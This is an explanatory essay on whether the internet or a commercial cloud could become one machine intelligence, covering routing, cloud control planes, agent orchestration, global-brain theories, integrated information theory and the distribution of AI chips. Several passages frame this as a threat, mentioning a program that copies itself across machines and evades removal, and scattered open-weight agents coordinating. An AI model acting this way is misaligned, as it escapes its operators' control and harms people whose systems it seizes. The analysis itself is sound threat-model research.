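# Could the internet or a commercial cloud become a single machine intelligence?

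## What would count as one intelligence spread over a network?

A networked machine intelligence is an artificial intelligence whose parts run on many computers and work together as one. Small versions run inside data centres every day. A version on the scale of the whole internet is hypothetical, and people disagree about whether it could exist.

The usual candidates are the internet and commercial clouds. The internet is the worldwide set of independently run networks that exchange data by common rules. A commercial cloud is computing that customers rent from data centres which one company owns and runs through common software. Both connect enormous numbers of machines, but they differ in who controls them, and much of the argument depends on that difference.

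### How the internet works

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that each carry the address of their destination. A router, a machine that joins several links, reads the address, looks up the next step and forwards the packet. By design, it needs no record of the conversation the packet belongs to. *Architectural Principles of the Internet* (Carpenter, 1996) sets out the view of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers, that the network should deliver packets as efficiently and flexibly as it can and that everything else should be done at the edges. Information about an exchange between two computers should be kept only in those two computers, so that it is lost only if one of them breaks down. The document also places "the intelligence" at the ends of the network, using the word to mean data processing rather than thought.

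Routers still have to learn where the addresses are. Each independent network, such as a telephone company's, a university's or a government department's, has its own operator. The operators use a set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, to announce their own addresses to the rest of the world and learn about everyone else's, according to APNIC's *BGP in review for 2025* (2026). APNIC is the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

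*BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026) describes how routers exchange routes. A router receives a route to a block of addresses from a neighbouring network and compares it with the routes it already holds. If the new route is better, the router stores it and announces it to its own neighbours, giving itself as the next hop. If a neighbour later withdraws a route, the router looks for an alternative and, if it has none, passes on the withdrawal. Many small exchanges like these between neighbours produce the whole map of the internet.

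Huston concludes, however, that there is no single authoritative view of the internet's routes. In January 2026 he counted about 77,900 separate networks in the older of the internet's two addressing systems, about 11,400 of which carried traffic for others. The number of visible routes varied by around 50,000 across 1,026 observation points, in a table of about a million. An overloaded router may also drop updates, and because BGP has no periodic refresh, the router can keep advertising "ghost" routes to places that no one can reach any more.

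Every cable and router has an owner, but as Carpenter wrote, "nobody owns the Internet, there is no centralized control". A quarter of a century later, the Internet Society's *Internet Way of Networking* (2020) also described the internet as having no centre or central authority, and credited its success largely to that. Anyone who wanted all these networks to do something new together would have to persuade, pay or compel their operators, or break into the networks.

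### How a cloud works

By contrast, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its data centres into separate "availability zones", so a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running. Each zone consists of one or more data centres with their own backup power and network connections. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a physical location with several zones. AWS lists 39 regions containing 124 zones, joined by nearly 20 million kilometres of optical fibre.

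A cloud's control plane, the software that determines what runs where and who may do what, is the part that matters most here. In an example from AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, a customer asks for a new machine. The control plane finds a physical computer with spare capacity, assigns it a network connection, prepares storage, generates the machine's credentials and applies the security rules. What AWS calls the data plane then does the actual work, such as running the machine and reading and writing files. AWS deliberately keeps the data plane simpler and considers the control plane more likely to fail.

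No software can start a program on an arbitrary machine on the internet, but cloud companies' engineers have built control planes that can do this within their own data centres. Even so, the programs on a cloud don't share an aim just because one company runs the machines. A bank, a games studio and a hospital may rent machines in the same building, and the control plane only assigns their unrelated programs to machines.

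The two structures overlap, because a large cloud is one of the internet's member networks. By Huston's figures, Amazon's main network alone announced almost 5 per cent of all addresses announced in the internet's older addressing system at the end of 2025, second only to a network of the US Department of Defense.

### Model, instance, agent, orchestrator

Suppose that a family wants a week by the sea in April for under 2,000 euros, and turns to an AI for help.

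*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims for the field, describes models as the engine of AI systems. A chatbot's model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for computing with them. Training sets the weights, which can then be stored in a file without being used.

An instance is one running copy of the model. (AWS uses the same word for a rented machine.) The company that offers the chatbot may run thousands of instances at once, all with identical weights. The instance serving this family has no access to what another family typed into a different instance, unless somebody has built a channel between the two. If the family asks once about the holiday, the instance writes a few paragraphs about pleasant places on the coast.

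An agent is an instance with tools and a task, and it takes many steps by itself. For example, it might search for fares, find that the cheap flights fall in term time, try the following week, look for a flat, and continue until it has a plan or reaches a limit. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The Singapore Consensus definition adds that an agent can delegate tasks to other agents and works with little or no human oversight, two features that matter for a threat.

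An orchestrator planning a trip gives the flights to one agent, the lodgings to another and the school calendar to a third, then uses their results to write the plan. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built its research tool this way. A lead agent drew up a strategy and typically started three to five subagents in parallel, each with its own share of the search. The lead agent had to divide the work carefully. When it gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

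These instances might all run in one company's data centres, but they don't have to. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download; the Singapore Consensus calls such models open-weight. Copies of an open-weight model can run on computers with different owners, so a set of near-identical agents could end up scattered over the internet.

### Four different proposals

People who ask whether the internet could become intelligent may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

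One proposal is an unplanned intelligence. Machines that people installed for email, video and banking would become so numerous and so closely linked that the network itself would begin to solve problems of its own, although nobody designed it to. This would not require a model or a training run. People usually compare such a network to a brain, with computers or web pages in place of nerve cells.

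Spreading a single model's computation over many machines is much more ordinary. Large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the weights among many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another for every word of the answer. It is an open question how far apart the chips can be before delays in passing these results make the model too slow to be useful.

Another possibility is a group of agents, each complete in itself, that coordinate by sending messages. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses the term "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for general intelligence that a network of agents reaches although none of them has it alone. An agent removed from the group can still do a task such as planning a holiday, whereas a chip removed from a spread-out model holds only a slice of the model's numbers,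 which is useless by itself.

Finally, the intelligence might consist of people and machines together. In the early 1980s Peter Russell named this idea the "global brain", meaning a planetary network of people and their devices that processes information as a whole. Of the four proposals, it is the hardest to refute and the least informative, because companies and governments with computers already fit much of the description. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably makes the notion of patchwork AGI trivial. They still count the collective as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the machines choose the objectives, coordinate the work and hire human experts for narrow tasks. If people choose the objectives, "an organisation with good tools" seems a more natural description.

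A hostile program that seizes other people's computers gives its operator hardware. The operator could use it to run one model spread across the machines, a crowd of agents, or nothing intelligent at all, so seizure is not a fifth proposal.

### A test for unity

Four questions help distinguish one intelligence from a group of separate ones. Do the parts share information soon enough for it to be useful? Do they settle on one course of action when several are possible? Do they carry it out together? Does the whole survive the loss of some parts?

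The answer to each of the four questions is a matter of degree. The question about survival differs from the rest because it concerns toughness more than unity. A person with only one heart still has one mind. The question belongs in the test because the subject is a threat, and somebody can stop a system that depends on a single machine by unplugging that machine. A system can do well on one question and worse on another. In Anthropic's research tool, as the company described it in June 2025, the lead agent settled the plan, so the tool did well on common decision. It did worse on sharing, since the subagents could not coordinate with each other, and a single slow subagent could hold up the entire system.

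Something that passes the test is one system, but a separate measure is needed to tell whether it is intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues take general intelligence to be the ability to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. They would judge a collective by whether it regularly solves problems that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

A classic search engine is one system with a narrow ability. Its operator splits an index of the web among many computers, sends each query to a large number of them and merges their results into one ranked list. The operator also keeps spare copies, so losing some machines makes little difference to the user. The answers to all four questions about unity are therefore yes, or nearly so. But the parts jointly determine only the order of a list, and the owner chose that task for them.

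A stock market is almost the opposite case. Its prices combine what thousands of traders know, and can reflect more information than any one of them has. But the traders do not agree on a common course of action. Every purchase is also a sale, often by someone who has drawn the opposite conclusion. A market easily survives the departure of one trader, though it may depend heavily on equipment that all of them share. On 7 July 2025 a fire in the Ramses Central telecommunications building in Cairo disrupted Egypt's internet service and, as Huston records, also led to a temporary suspension of trading on the city's stock exchange.

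A market of AI agents could count as AGI under the patchwork hypothesis, but by the four questions above it would not be one intelligence, however much it achieved. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish group agents, such as corporations, which act as coherent entities, from systems such as financial markets, in which separate decisions produce abilities beyond those of any participant. They allow that AGI might arrive by either route, and in one passage describe it as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. Such a market could still be dangerous in the way a financial crash is. There would be no single plan to discover or planner to stop, so it would require different defences from those needed against a unified adversary.

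An ant colony passes all four parts. Ants lay scent trails that lead others to food, a colony that has to move can settle on one new nest, the workers carry the brood there together, and the colony survives the loss of many workers, though losing the queen is more serious. No ant holds the plan or gives orders, so the lack of an owner or central controller does not by itself rule out a single intelligence on the internet. But evolution has shaped ants' inherited responses for the good of the colony, while the internet's 77,900 networks share only rules for passing packets, and their operators have separate and often competing interests. Unity also does not guarantee broad ability, since an ant colony is thoroughly unified but can solve only the few kinds of problem that ants have long faced.

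### Intelligence and consciousness

Talk of a network "waking up" conflates intelligence with consciousness. Intelligence, in the sense used here, is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across varied circumstances. Consciousness is having experience, so that being in pain or seeing red feels like something. A system might be quite intelligent without being conscious at all. Chess programs beat every human player, but few people believe that the programs experience anything.

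The threat depends on intelligence. A program that finds the weak points in a hospital's computers, copies itself and evades removal does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. Researchers can also measure intelligence by setting tasks and counting successes, but they have no agreed test for consciousness, even in many animals.

A machine without an inner life could still want things in the sense that bears on danger. This requires only that something steers the system towards an outcome and keeps steering when the first attempt fails. The family's holiday agent does that when it gives up on one week in April and tries the next. Groups can do it too. Tomašev and colleagues, drawing on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, say that a group agent may have representational and motivational states distinct from those of its members, roughly beliefs and aims of its own. A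 corporation can pursue a takeover that several of its directors privately dislike, and it does not have to feel anything to do so.

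## Could the internet wake up by itself?

People compared electrical networks with brains well before computers existed. Hillis (2009), in *A Forebrain for the World Mind*, quotes Nathaniel Hawthorne, who wrote in 1851, with the telegraph in mind, that electricity had made the world of matter "a great nerve" and the globe "a vast head, a brain". Later writers made much the same comparison with telephones and then with the web, and some predicted that the network would begin to think without anyone designing it to.

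### From a world encyclopaedia to a waking network

Histories of the idea usually include H. G. Wells's *World Brain* (1938), although Wells was describing an institution whose staff and readers would do all the thinking. He wanted a permanent world encyclopaedia, open to everyone, with a large staff continuously indexing and updating human knowledge. He hoped that a common understanding would lead to peace.

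In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Francis Heylighen sorts thinkers about a global brain into three traditions. Encyclopedists such as Wells want a universal store of knowledge. Organicists treat society as a living body, with railways for arteries. Emergentists expect a higher level of consciousness to appear once people communicate closely enough. Only emergentists predict anything like waking up. The organicist Herbert Spencer, writing in the late nineteenth century, thought that a society's consciousness stays spread among its members, with no organ that feels on behalf of the rest. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the best-known emergentist, held that evolution brings more connections and with them more consciousness, and that the earth would end up inside "a single thinking envelope".

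Arthur C. Clarke turned this into a story about machines. In "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the mid-1960s, engineers join the world's telephone exchanges by satellite, and soon afterwards every telephone on earth rings at once. The characters work out that the switches in the exchanges resemble nerve cells and that the merged network has passed a critical number of them, which is the only cause Clarke gives for its waking up.

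Peter Russell made a similar argument about people in *The Global Brain* (1982). The brain was then thought to have about ten billion nerve cells, and the world would soon have about ten billion people. In 1995 the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress and Barczys argued that complex systems tend to shift to a new level of organisation when they have enough components and those components also communicate fast and intensely enough, which the internet would make possible. Heylighen calls the numerical argument a coarse analogy. He points out that the usual estimate for the brain has since risen to about 100 billion cells, so it no longer matches the world's population.

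Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the idea its best-known wording in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". He pointed to growth in connectivity, bandwidth, archives and computer speed, but did not explain how these would produce a mind.

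The mathematician Ben Goertzel came closer to an engineering proposal. Heylighen's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* describes Goertzel's 1996 "WorldWideBrain" as an intelligence that would emerge from a worldwide community of software agents. In *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001), Goertzel imagined a purpose-built AI on a server farm that would read much of the net and add to it by writing pages, posting messages and trading. He has said that he doesn't expect humanlike consciousness to evolve spontaneously from the net, so somebody would have to build the central part.

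Heylighen complained that none of the proposals he had read made clear how the network would learn, think or solve problems. He and his doctoral student Johan Bollen set out to explain this.

### Links that strengthen with use

Connections between nerve cells in the brain grow stronger when the cells are active together, a principle known as Hebb's rule. *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) proposed that links between web pages should likewise grow stronger as readers move between the pages. Its companion paper, *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996), gives the rules. When a reader follows a link from page A to page B, software adds 1 to the strength of that link and 0.3 to the link from B back to A, on the assumption that association runs both ways. If the reader then goes on from B to C, the software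 adds 0.5 to a direct link from A to C, even if that link was not visible before.

Suppose a small website has pages about a seaside town, the local railway and a campsite at the end of the line. The author has linked the town page to the railway page and the railway page to the campsite page. All link strengths start at zero, and the site will display any other link once its strength reaches 5. Ten readers go from the town to the railway to the campsite. A direct link from the town to the campsite then appears, and the next ten readers take it.

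| Link | Strength after the first ten readers | Strength after the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| Town to railway | 10 | 10 |
| Railway to campsite | 10 | 10 |
| Town to campsite | 5 | 15 |
| Railway to town | 3 | 3 |
| Campsite to railway | 3 | 3 |
| Campsite to town | 0 | 3 |

The shortcut has overtaken the route that produced it without anyone planning it. On a larger site, the same process can shorten a path of any length one step at a time, even though each adjustment uses only the last two steps of a reader's path.

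Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on the 150 most frequent nouns in a collection of English texts. They gave the links small random strengths, showed each visitor a word with its ten strongest links, and asked for the best association. Two experiments each drew over 600 volunteers, who made about ten choices apiece, though the abstract gives a total of several thousand volunteers. The list under "mind" at first began with "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 choices across the network, it began with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The nouns also formed clusters that no one had specified, such as one for time containing "century", "evening" and "week". In the second experiment, at least 6 of the 20 strongest links had gained strength from the two indirect rules before visitors began choosing them.

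Words with many incoming links drew more visitors, who strengthened those links further, so less popular words did worse. In the first experiment, almost every path ended in the same cluster. Bollen and Heylighen used the rule for return links only in the second experiment, where it reduced the problem. The clusters from the two experiments overlapped by 76 per cent despite different visitors and starting strengths, but Bollen and Heylighen say two runs are too few to establish that the process is stable.

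So the mechanism works, at least on 150 nouns and one server. It learns which things its readers already associate. If the campsite closes but its page stays online, readers will keep following the link and its strength will keep rising, because the software counts clicks and can't detect whether anyone found a place to camp. Bollen and Heylighen saw this problem and suggested counting only visits that last a while, or letting readers rate pages. Even with these corrections, the network can't write a missing page and has no goal that would require one.

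Heylighen and Bollen also envisaged a "thinking Web", in which software would pass a query along the links, so that a search for a dog licking a mirror would also activate "animal", "touching" and "glass". The search might then find a document about animals that like to touch glass surfaces, even if it mentioned neither dogs nor mirrors. This is a good way to find an answer that somebody has already written down. A later stage would discover new rules from the accumulated data, but they admitted that the available techniques were not yet integrated.

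They also left open how users' conflicting goals could merge into goals for the whole. They argued that people lose little by sharing knowledge and so should be willing to add to a common store, but conceded that "huge obstacles" stood in the way of anything more. A shared memory without shared goals would do well on the first of the four questions about unity, which concerns sharing information, but poorly on the question about settling on one course of action.

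### The forecast of 2009

Thirteen years later, Heylighen said that the internet could become conscious within a decade if people put as much effort into this as they had put into social networking sites, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Could the net become self-aware?* (2009). That piece is a digest of a *New Scientist* article of the same name, which appeared in the print edition of 2 May 2009 (Robert Sawyer, *New Scientist on "The Unknown Internet"*, 2009).

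When the decade ended in 2019, nobody had shown the internet to be conscious. Strictly, this does not refute the forecast, because its condition had not been met. Social networking companies went on building social networks, and the large sums that later went into AI paid for models that engineers trained on purpose in data centres.

It still deserves little weight. The link experiments gave some reason to think that more effort would produce a better-organised web, but none to think it would produce a conscious one. Heylighen also meant something modest by consciousness. In another passage from the same article, which Gizmodo quoted, he described adding it as a matter of "fine-tuning and increasing control" and said that people would probably not notice much difference at first, so it's hard to see what observation in 2019 could have proved him wrong.

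### Koch's count, and integrated information

In Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012), the neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that the internet had about 10<sup>18</sup> transistors, based on several billion computers with hundreds of millions of transistors each. That is a thousand times the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in a human brain. He said it might already "feel like something" to be the internet. In a later WIRED interview, which Carvalho (2014) quoted on a mailing list, Koch raised the estimate to 10<sup>19</sup> but said that the comparison with the brain depended on how integrated the internet was.

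Counts of synapses and transistors don't measure the same thing, because a synapse is a connection between two cells, while a transistor is a switch that usually responds to a handful of others on the same chip. A large number of nerve cells may also not be enough for consciousness. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, as Tononi and Koch (2014) point out in *Consciousness*. Yet patients who lose nearly all of it have trouble walking and speaking clearly but report no loss of consciousness. Tononi and Koch attribute this to the cerebellum's wiring, which forms small modules that work largely independently of one another.

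Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, or IIT, is an attempt to measure what the cerebellum lacks. The theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system has causes and effects on itself as a whole that its parts do not have separately. The measure, written Φ (phi), is calculated in steps:

1. Take a set of components in their present state. For every component and every combination of them, work out what that state implies about the set's possible past and future states. The result is the set's cause-effect structure.
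2. Cut the set in two at its weakest point, where the cut makes the least difference, and see how much of the structure changes. That amount is Φ. If nothing changes, Φ is zero and the whole is nothing more than its parts.
3. Repeat this for other sets of components. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest Φ counts as conscious. Tononi and Koch call this rule exclusion.

Two lamps, each with its own switch, have a Φ of zero, because separating them changes nothing. Two components that each copy the other's last state have a Φ above zero, because cutting the connection between them removes the information each one's state gives about the other.

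Tononi and Koch apply the rule to the 200 million fibres that join the two halves of the brain. They predict that if a surgeon could gradually weaken these fibres, one experience would suddenly become two when Φ for the whole brain fell below Φ for each half. The internet looks much more like the divided brain, with dense activity inside each machine and comparatively thin links between machines. If so, under IIT it would count as a large number of separate things. No one can confirm this by calculation, because it is impossible in practice to work out Φ precisely for any realistic system.

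The separate things would hardly be conscious either. Tononi and Koch conclude that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even when running a faithful simulation of a human brain. Their reason, according to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is that each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the system. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a physical computer would probably break down into many parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever software it ran. But a silicon brain with a causal structure like that of a natural brain could be conscious.

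*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives an example, adapted from work by Findlay and colleagues in 2024, of two systems that behave the same but have very different Φ. A small network has a Φ of 391.25 ibits, the theory's unit. A 117-unit computer that produces the same output from the same input has a Φ below 6.

Koch's later statements follow this line. In an undated talk abstract, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, he says that IIT predicts that conventional computers "will not experience anything", and that human-level consciousness would need hardware built like a brain. In 2008 he and Tononi had answered yes to the question in the title of their paper *Can Machines Be Conscious?*. Both statements can be true, since a machine need not be a conventional computer. But today's internet consists mostly of conventional computers, so the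 theory Koch helped to develop undermines the suggestion he made to Slate.

The theory has experimental support in people. When researchers stimulate the cortex of a conscious person with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and varied, and in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it becomes local or uniform. This is weaker evidence about silicon, where there is no independent way to check the theory's conclusion. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recounts a challenge to that conclusion from the philosopher David Chalmers. IIT requires examining every possible subsystem and level of description and keeping the one with the highest Φ, so he asks why an ordinary computer shouldn't have some Φ as well. Many other philosophers are functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of. They reject the theory's conclusion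 altogether, but they would still want to know what the internet as a whole does that resembles the work of a mind.

### Is the United States conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that some very large groups do resemble minds in this respect. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) addresses materialists, who believe that minds are entirely physical. Most of them accept that rabbits are conscious. They would say the same of intelligent aliens with quite different bodies, since refusing would be prejudice in favour of life on Earth. Schwitzgebel then describes aliens whose thinking is spread over detachable limbs that signal to one another, and others whose heads contain colonies of insects instead of nerve cells. If these aliens behave as intelligently as people do, it seems arbitrary to deny them consciousness just because their parts are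 separate.

The argument's last step applies it to the United States, whose parts are people who exchange enormous amounts of information. The country monitors its own condition, defends its borders, negotiates with other countries and corrects some of its mistakes. It may be less intelligent than a person, but so is a rabbit, and rabbits are generally thought to be conscious. Schwitzgebel's conclusion depends on his premises, so a reader who finds it absurd may prefer to reject one of them.

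Tononi and Koch state that a group of individuals is not conscious. Under exclusion, only the people count, because they have a higher Φ than the loose group they form. But if the group ever became more integrated than its members, the members would have to stop being conscious, even if they went on talking normally. The philosopher Ned Block had already devised a thought experiment against ruling out minds made of other minds. He imagined a traveller whose body gradually replaces its ordinary matter with particles that are tiny spaceships with conscious crews. If the particles behave like ordinary matter and the traveller notices no change, it is odd to say that he has lost consciousness.

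François Kammerer replied to Schwitzgebel in 2015 with a narrower ban, under which a group isn't conscious if it behaves like a mind only because its conscious members think about the group. Soldiers and tax officials know that they are acting for the United States, and the country couldn't function if they didn't. The crews in Block's story don't need to think about the traveller. The ban therefore seems to rule out consciousness in the United States without ruling it out in the traveller, although it isn't obvious why members' thoughts about the whole should make that difference.

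The argument applies only partly to the internet. Much of what makes the United States resemble a mind comes from institutions that can commit the whole country to a policy, and the internet has no such institutions.

### What would train the whole?

In the Slate article, the philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Koch that the internet was the right kind of material for a planetary mind, but thought consciousness in it "unlikely in the extreme". He argued that the connections in brains are organised to serve particular purposes, and that a network designed for quite different purposes would have to acquire the same organisation by luck. The physicist Sean Carroll similarly objected that natural selection shaped brains over millions of generations, and he saw nothing comparable pushing the internet towards consciousness.

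Both objections apply to intelligence as much as to consciousness, and they are the most serious problem for the idea. Connections can be arranged in a great many ways, but only a few arrangements solve problems. Every known intelligent system got its arrangement from a process that favoured better performance. In animals, that process is natural selection followed by learning. Engineers train a neural network by scoring its output and changing its connections to improve the score. Tononi and Koch describe simulated creatures that had to navigate mazes. Over 60,000 generations of selection, the creatures that did better also had more integrated brains. But there were many creatures to select from, and each succeeded or failed as a whole.

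There is only one internet and it leaves no offspring, so natural selection cannot act on it as a unit. Selection does act on things inside it, such as websites, companies and malware. Blackmore (2009), in *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines*, suggests that all copied information is under selection and spreads whenever it can, regardless of the consequences. This selection may well produce cleverer and more harmful items, but it also favours items that copy themselves at the network's expense.

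Training the internet as a whole would require a score for its overall performance and a way to adjust its parts to improve that score. Bollen and Heylighen noted that the web of 1996 had neither goals nor a feedback loop to correct its errors. "It evolves, but does not adapt", they wrote. Their rules would supply part of such a loop, using clicks as the score. Search engines and recommendation systems now adjust to users' behaviour on a far larger scale, but each company does this on its own service and for its own profit.

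The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski was more favourable to the possibility in an answer for Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006). He observed that the internet regulates itself, finding routes for its packets and coping with far more growth than its inventors imagined. He added that, for all anyone knew, it was already aware of itself. The internet does regulate itself, but the purpose is to deliver packets, and doing that well brings it no closer to planning or reasoning.

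Heylighen also raises a difficulty from biology. Evolution has sometimes turned separate individuals into parts of a larger one, as when single cells formed the first animals. Such transitions are rare because members who take the benefits without contributing can ruin the group unless it has controls to stop them. He and Donald Campbell proposed that shared culture could provide these controls for humanity, since people who communicate closely put pressure on one another to conform. John Stewart, an evolutionist, thought that rulers would come to suppress cheating because they gain from a community that works. These are plausible accounts of how human societies become more cooperative, but they depend on people, laws and governments, so they give little support to the idea that a mind could arise unnoticed in the machines.

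In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether the internet could wake up, as part of a discussion of better networks and organisations as one of several paths to intelligence far above the human level. He addresses the objection that machine intelligence is hard enough to build deliberately and so is unlikely to appear by accident. In his more plausible version, many people work over many years to improve search methods, data formats, software agents and the rules by which those agents interact. Eventually the network lacks only one ingredient, and when someone supplies it, a unified intelligence may develop very fast. Bostrom remarks that this path then merges with ordinary AI research. The missing ingredient would presumably be a program that somebody wrote or trained.

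Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, which networks could achieve without becoming one mind. He defines it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. To show what numbers alone might do, he imagines a planet with Earth's present technology and a million times its population, where hundreds of thousands of scientists of Einstein's rank would be alive at once. Such a civilisation would do best on problems that people can split into parts and work on separately. Bostrom allows that a collective might become a single intellect if its members became integrated closely enough. Those members would already be intelligent before they joined, unlike the switches in Clarke's telephone exchanges.

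## How much computing power is there, and who holds it?

Bostrom's collective would need many members that are already capable on their own. The number of AI instances that could run at once depends on the world's computing power, and who could direct them depends partly on who owns that computing power. Large models run mainly on AI chips, which are processors designed to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Five American companies own most of these chips.

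### The world's AI chips

AI chips vary too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing power well, so the research organisation Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts each one as 2.3 H100s.

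Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Together, these could in theory perform about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. The total is rough, since most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It is also going out of date quickly, because the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

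Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there.

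The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
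| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (xAI before SpaceX bought it) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to 6.1 million, or about 30 per cent of everything sold by then. Much of the rest ranks adverts, recommends videos or serves other cloud customers. Google DeepMind used only about a third of what Google owned. Using most of the world's AI chips for one purpose would require the agreement of several rival companies and many of their customers, or a way to get round them.

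### The largest data centres

A single site can now hold more than a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's database lists these as the largest:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
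| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch bases its figures on satellite images, permits and company statements, and reports that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Epoch also estimates that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

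Colossus 2 has about 7 per cent as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. It may not be a single machine, because Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. Several companies may also share a data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) names three users of this one: SpaceXAI, its competitor Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes programming tools.

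### Phones and home computers

Consumer devices far outnumber AI chips, but each is far weaker. In the table below, the figures for phones and personal computers are round assumptions, meant to be only roughly right. The figures for the H100's memory capacity and memory read speed come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

| Device | Number | Memory each | Operations per second each | Data read from memory per second |
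|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 4 billion | 8 GB | 10 trillion | 50 GB |
| Personal computer | 1 billion | 16 GB | 10 trillion | 100 GB |
| H100-equivalent | 20.2 million | 80 GB | 1,979 trillion | 3,350 GB |

By this count, the phones alone match the world's AI chips in operations per second and have about 20 times as much memory. But these totals greatly overstate what the phones could do together.

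Part of the reason is that a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A billion phones therefore can't write one answer a billion times faster than one phone. For every token, the processor also has to fetch weights from memory, and it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight.

Suppose a phone runs a small model stored at half a byte per weight. The phone's memory delivers 50 GB a second, which is 100 billion weights a second, enough for 200 billion operations. The processor can do 10 trillion operations a second, so about 98 per cent of its advertised speed goes unused while the model writes its answer.

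An H100 with only one user would leave an even larger share of its speed unused. Data centres avoid this by handling many conversations together, so each weight fetched from memory serves hundreds of people. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips running a large model for users who each submit 8,000 tokens of text. Adding users raises the rack's total output up to about 870 users, when the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit. A phone usually has one user and little memory to spare for anyone else's conversation. It also runs on a battery, slows down when it gets hot and goes offline without warning.

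Some models don't fit on one device. A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, needs 1,000 GB of memory to store them at one byte each. A good home graphics card might have 24 GB, so the weights would take at least 42 cards, before any working memory. They would take 125 phones if each phone gave up all of its 8 GB. The devices would have to exchange results for every token over home connections far slower than the links inside a server rack.

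Consumer hardware is much better suited to running separate copies of smaller models than to running one very large model. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. That comparison is based on question-answering tests and users' preferences, which poorly predict how well a model handles tasks lasting many hours. But it suggests that scattered home computers could run many fairly capable agents.

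### What a large open-weight model needs

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable open model on Epoch's index in May 2026. Its one trillion parameters take up half a byte each, or 500 GB in total. That is half as much as in the example above, because the model stores its parameters less precisely. Holding the parameters alone requires at least 21 graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each, or seven H100s.

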